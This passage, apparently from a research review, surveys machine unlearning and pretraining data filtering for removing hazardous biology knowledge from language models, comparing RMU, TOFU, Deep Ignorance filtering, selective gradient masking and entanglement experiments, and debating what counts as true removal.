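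According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), RMU can lower the WMDP biology score without greatly lowering the score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. But the MMLU score is an average, and like SCALPEL's average over 24 tasks, it can hide serious damage to a few subjects. A fall from 60% to 25% on four biology subjects would lower the MMLU average by only about 2.5 points. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods like RMU for disturbing a model's activity indiscriminately, even where the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep overlap.

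### Damage grows with closeness

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied how the damage from removing knowledge spreads, using facts that could not have been in any model's earlier training data. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained two models on all 4,000 pairs. Then they tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They tested for damage at three distances from the forgotten material: the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world.

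In the case Maini and colleagues describe in most detail, Llama-2-7B had to forget ten invented authors. The method raised the loss on questions about those ten and lowered it on questions about the other invented authors. Maini and colleagues scored the answers by how much of the correct wording they contained. The score dropped sharply for the other invented authors, dropped less for real authors, and hardly changed for world facts.

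The method therefore did the most damage to the only group it was meant to protect. But this protection was limited, because in five passes the method used at most 1,000 of the 3,800 questions it was supposed to preserve.

How the model learned the facts may matter as well as how close their subjects are. It learned about all the invented authors in one short period of training and in the same format, but learned about real authors and the world during pretraining. Comparing real authors with world facts is fairer, since both came from pretraining. Even in that comparison, the probability the model gave the right answers about real authors did not fall along with the wording score, so some of the knowledge may have remained. In other runs, the scores collapsed together and the model wrote gibberish.

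### Leaving biology out of the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed threat-related biology from the text before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and others on filtered text.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches each document for words on a list drawn from 24,453 documents on threat-related biology, and approves any document that contains fewer than two. More than 90% of documents pass. In the second stage, a small language model classifies the rest by content. The strictest version of the filter skips this stage and drops every document that the first stage doesn't approve, which is 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a final phase. A milder version uses the second stage in the final phase and drops 5.0% of documents there. Filtering took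 less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

The researchers could not measure the effect with the original WMDP, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions and they had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. They therefore used two harder versions. One leaves out questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. The other hides the list of options from the model and compares the probability it assigns to each answer separately.

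On the version without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, filtering lowered the score less than circuit breaking did. Circuit breaking, much like RMU, disrupts a finished model's activity on harmful text. The general tests included a set on school and college biology. O'Brien and colleagues describe the effects on general abilities as minor and saw no net loss outside biology. It probably helped that they made up for the missing documents, so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

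The filtered models still did well on biology questions that came with a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed stored facts but left the ability to read and reason about them. This limits filtering's value as a safeguard, but it also shows that a model can reason about biology in a text without being able to recall the same facts from memory.

Filtering may not work for every trait. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can acquire without such facts.

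### Confining biology to a few weights

Filtering depends on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier finds 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A medical article may also explain some biology in passing, and a filter has to keep or drop the whole article.

Shilov and colleagues train the model on all the articles but control which weights the biology articles can change. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the method switches the reserved weights off so that the model learns to work without them. The remaining articles train the whole model as usual. After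 training, the researchers set the reserved weights to 0.

The three-weight model shows the effect of masking. Let A = w1 + w2 be biology and B = w2 + w3 be medicine, with all three weights starting at 0. Ten ordinary training steps of size 0.1 on A raise w1 and w2 to 1, so A reaches 2, and B reaches 1 through transfer. If w1 is the reserved weight, the same ten steps raise only w1, so A reaches 1 and B stays at 0. Setting w1 to 0 then removes all of A, whereas after ordinary training it would remove only half. Masking makes biology easier to remove, but it makes the model learn biology more slowly and blocks transfer to medicine.

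#### What removal cost

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7% of the text. They compared masking against two filters. The weak filter drops only the biology articles, and the strict one also drops articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

To make the damage easier to interpret, the researchers converted each model's loss into computing power. They trained ordinary models of four sizes, fitted a curve relating loss to computing power, and used it to work out how much less power an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

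| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The masked model's 38% means that an ordinary model would match it on the neighbouring subjects with 38% less computing power. The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than the ordinary model, because they were trained on other subjects in the time saved by leaving out biology. The paper gives the 5% figure as 6% in some places.

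The weak filter's 7% is evidence of transfer. This filter removed only biology articles and left more training time for everything else, yet the model still got worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment. Reading about biology must have helped with those subjects, so some loss is unavoidable for a model that has never read the biology articles. The masked model's 38% may partly reflect the same effect, since it also learned less of the biology in medical articles. But we can't separate this effect from accidental damage using these figures.

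#### Unlabelled text and slow learning

The main advantage of masking is that it still works when some labels are missing. Once the reserved weights start to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After removal, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The share that leaked into the other weights fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, but even the largest is tiny by current standards.

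In the Wikipedia experiment, the masked model had learned little biology even before the researchers switched off its reserved weights. At that point it was no better at biology than an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing power. Switching off the weights raised that figure to 99%, so much of the final loss reflects slow learning rather than removal. In a looser version, biology text could also change some of the common weights, and the figure was 30% before removal and 88% afterwards. A developer could give vetted biologists the full version of such a model and everyone else the reduced one.

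All these results measure how well a small model predicts Wikipedia. The models were too weak for a test like WMDP to be meaningful, so the experiment doesn't show that masking would remove a dangerous ability from a large model.

### Six models that differ only in their training

A common explanation for damage during unlearning is entanglement, where the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep use much the same structure inside the model. Most evidence for this came from studies that kept the model fixed and varied either the text to forget or the unlearning method, so anything else that changed along with these could have caused the difference in damage.

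In the experiment mentioned earlier, Wybitul and colleagues varied the model instead. They used selective gradient masking to separate biology from other subjects, but did not switch off the reserved weights afterwards. The six models had the same design as Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model. One had only ordinary training, four switched to masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training, and one used masking throughout.

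#### Measuring the separation

To check that this worked, the researchers took 1,024 passages from each group of subjects and averaged the model's final-layer activity over each passage. This gave one point per passage and a cloud of points for each group. The first measure compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them. In a simplified version, if passages typically lie 2 units from the centre of their own cloud and the two centres are 4 units apart, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. If the centres are 8 units apart, the score falls to 0.25. The other two measures compare the clouds as a whole, for example by calculating how far the points in one would have to move to match the other.

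On all three measures, biology moved away from other subjects as the share of masked training increased, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. Biology also moved away from the neighbouring subjects, but only about two-thirds as much as from the rest. Masking treated the neighbouring subjects and the rest alike, so comparing these two groups served as a check. They also moved apart, but three to four times less.

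#### Damage at equal forgetting

The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to each model. The first was RMU. The second, weighted gradient ascent, raises the loss on biology text, concentrating on the words the model predicts most confidently, while lowering it on other text. The third, weight divergence regularisation, trains on other text while pushing all the weights away from their original values.

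They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token had fallen by a third. The table shows how many times more damage was done to the least separated model than to the most separated ones, with the earlier results for distant subjects beside those for neighbouring ones.

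| Method | Subjects far from biology | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |
| Weight divergence regularisation | 1.3 times, with overlapping error bars | Same order, with overlapping error bars |

The results for gradient ascent are the most convincing. It did clearly less damage to the models with at least 60% masked training than to the others, and the separation measures had divided the models into the same two groups. Under RMU, the model with 20% masked training did about as well as the most separated ones, which doesn't fit the pattern.

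Medicine and the other neighbouring subjects are the hardest to protect, because they are close to biology and none of the methods was given text from them to preserve. RMU did so little damage to these subjects that the researchers could not tell which models were affected more. The fourfold difference found with RMU on distant subjects may therefore not extend to medicine.

#### What else changed

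Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than the entanglement. The most likely other change is where biology is stored, since masking also moves it into the reserved weights. A method that changes all the weights at once may do less damage when biology is stored in a small part of the model, whether or not the internal activity looks more separate.

The models may also have differed in biology knowledge before removal. Shilov and colleagues' masked model was already much worse at biology than an ordinary one at that stage, and the sixth model was trained in almost the same way. If the sixth model also started with less biology knowledge, it may have been easier to raise its biology loss by 0.4 without damaging other subjects. Comparing the models at the same final biology loss, as well as after the same rise, would help rule this out.

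The error bars also leave out variation between models trained the same way. The researchers repeated the unlearning five times with different random seeds, but they trained only one model at each level of masking.

Even with these limits, this is the most direct evidence so far that separation inside a model affects removability. But the evidence is about similar internal activity, not causally shared mechanism. Nobody disabled the components that matter for biology to see whether performance on medicine also fell. Two subjects could produce similar activity in the final layer while depending on different components in earlier layers.

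### What counts as removed

RMU did much less damage than the other two methods, but it may also have removed less. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the RMU model relearned biology with about a seventh of the further training that the masked and strictly filtered models needed. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as methods applied after training. Suppressed knowledge can return after later changes to a model, even ones made for harmless reasons. A retain–forget curve doesn't measure this, so a method can look precise on the curve because it hides the knowledge instead of removing it.

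#### A stricter definition

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for a much stronger result. Suppose a developer trained a model on a collection of text, D, and now has to remove the influence of one part, F. By their definition, unlearning succeeds only if the new model is indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from one trained from scratch on D without F.

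The model must therefore lose every ability that came from F, including those the developer would like to keep. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model on maths solutions without permission, and the model gets better at maths in general. The model would have to lose that general improvement, not just fail on those particular problems, unless a model trained without the solutions would have been just as good.

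Biology and medicine pose the same problem. Suppose a model scores 70 in medicine but would have scored 66 if trained without the biology text, so four points come from that text. A removal method that leaves the score at 70 has failed by this definition, because some of the text's influence remains. A method that lowers the score to 60 has done six points of avoidable damage. The weak filter's 7% penalty is a rough estimate of the unavoidable loss in a small model.

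Maini and colleagues applied this kind of standard to their invented authors by comparing each unlearned model with one never trained on the forgotten authors. For every question, they divided the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer. If these are 0.1 and 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests that the model has retained the right answer. They then used a statistical test to check whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution.

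All four unlearning methods failed this test when the models had to forget two authors. Two authors provide only 40 questions, and differences are hard to detect in such a small sample, so this is a clear failure. When the models had to forget more authors, some passed, but they had become unusable.

#### Why a developer may want something else

A developer worried about weapons would rather keep all 70 points in medicine. Safety depends on what the model can do, not on which text taught it. Retraining without F may not be safe, since the same dangerous facts could appear elsewhere in D. Yoon and colleagues agree that a retrained model might still know them, and that retraining a large model is often too expensive. But they argue that blocking dangerous answers is a different aim, though a worthwhile one, and that studies should state which aim they are pursuing. They count WMDP as a test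 of suppression because it has no retrained model for comparison.

The distinction matters because the same result can succeed for one purpose and fail for the other. A person who asks a company to delete their data has reason to object if the model still benefits from it. For biosecurity, the goal is to keep the benefit of the data while removing the dangerous knowledge. That may not always be possible. If the subjects to be kept, taken together, imply a dangerous fact, then, as with the span condition, no edit can remove the fact and leave all of them intact.

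### Cybersecurity and coding

In April 2026, Anthropic made two statements about cyber ability that correspond to different kinds of coupling. The first was about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations. Rathod (2026) quotes the company as calling the model's cyber skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is a claim about transfer, because it attributes the skills to training on other things. The researcher Beren (2026) doubts it in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* and suspects that explicit reinforcement learning was the main cause. Evidence from other models is mixed. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that coding training sometimes substantially harmed and sometimes clearly improved performance on interactive security challenges, depending on whether the training data taught the necessary security reasoning.

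The second statement concerns removability. In the announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company wrote of the model's cyber capabilities that "during its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". This describes only an attempt. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports the improvement in coding, and in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* the commentator Zvi judged the model stronger than its predecessor overall but similar in cyber ability. Either a successful selective reduction or training that did little for cyber skills would produce this pattern. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic would have to compare the model with one trained in the same way but without the attempted reduction.
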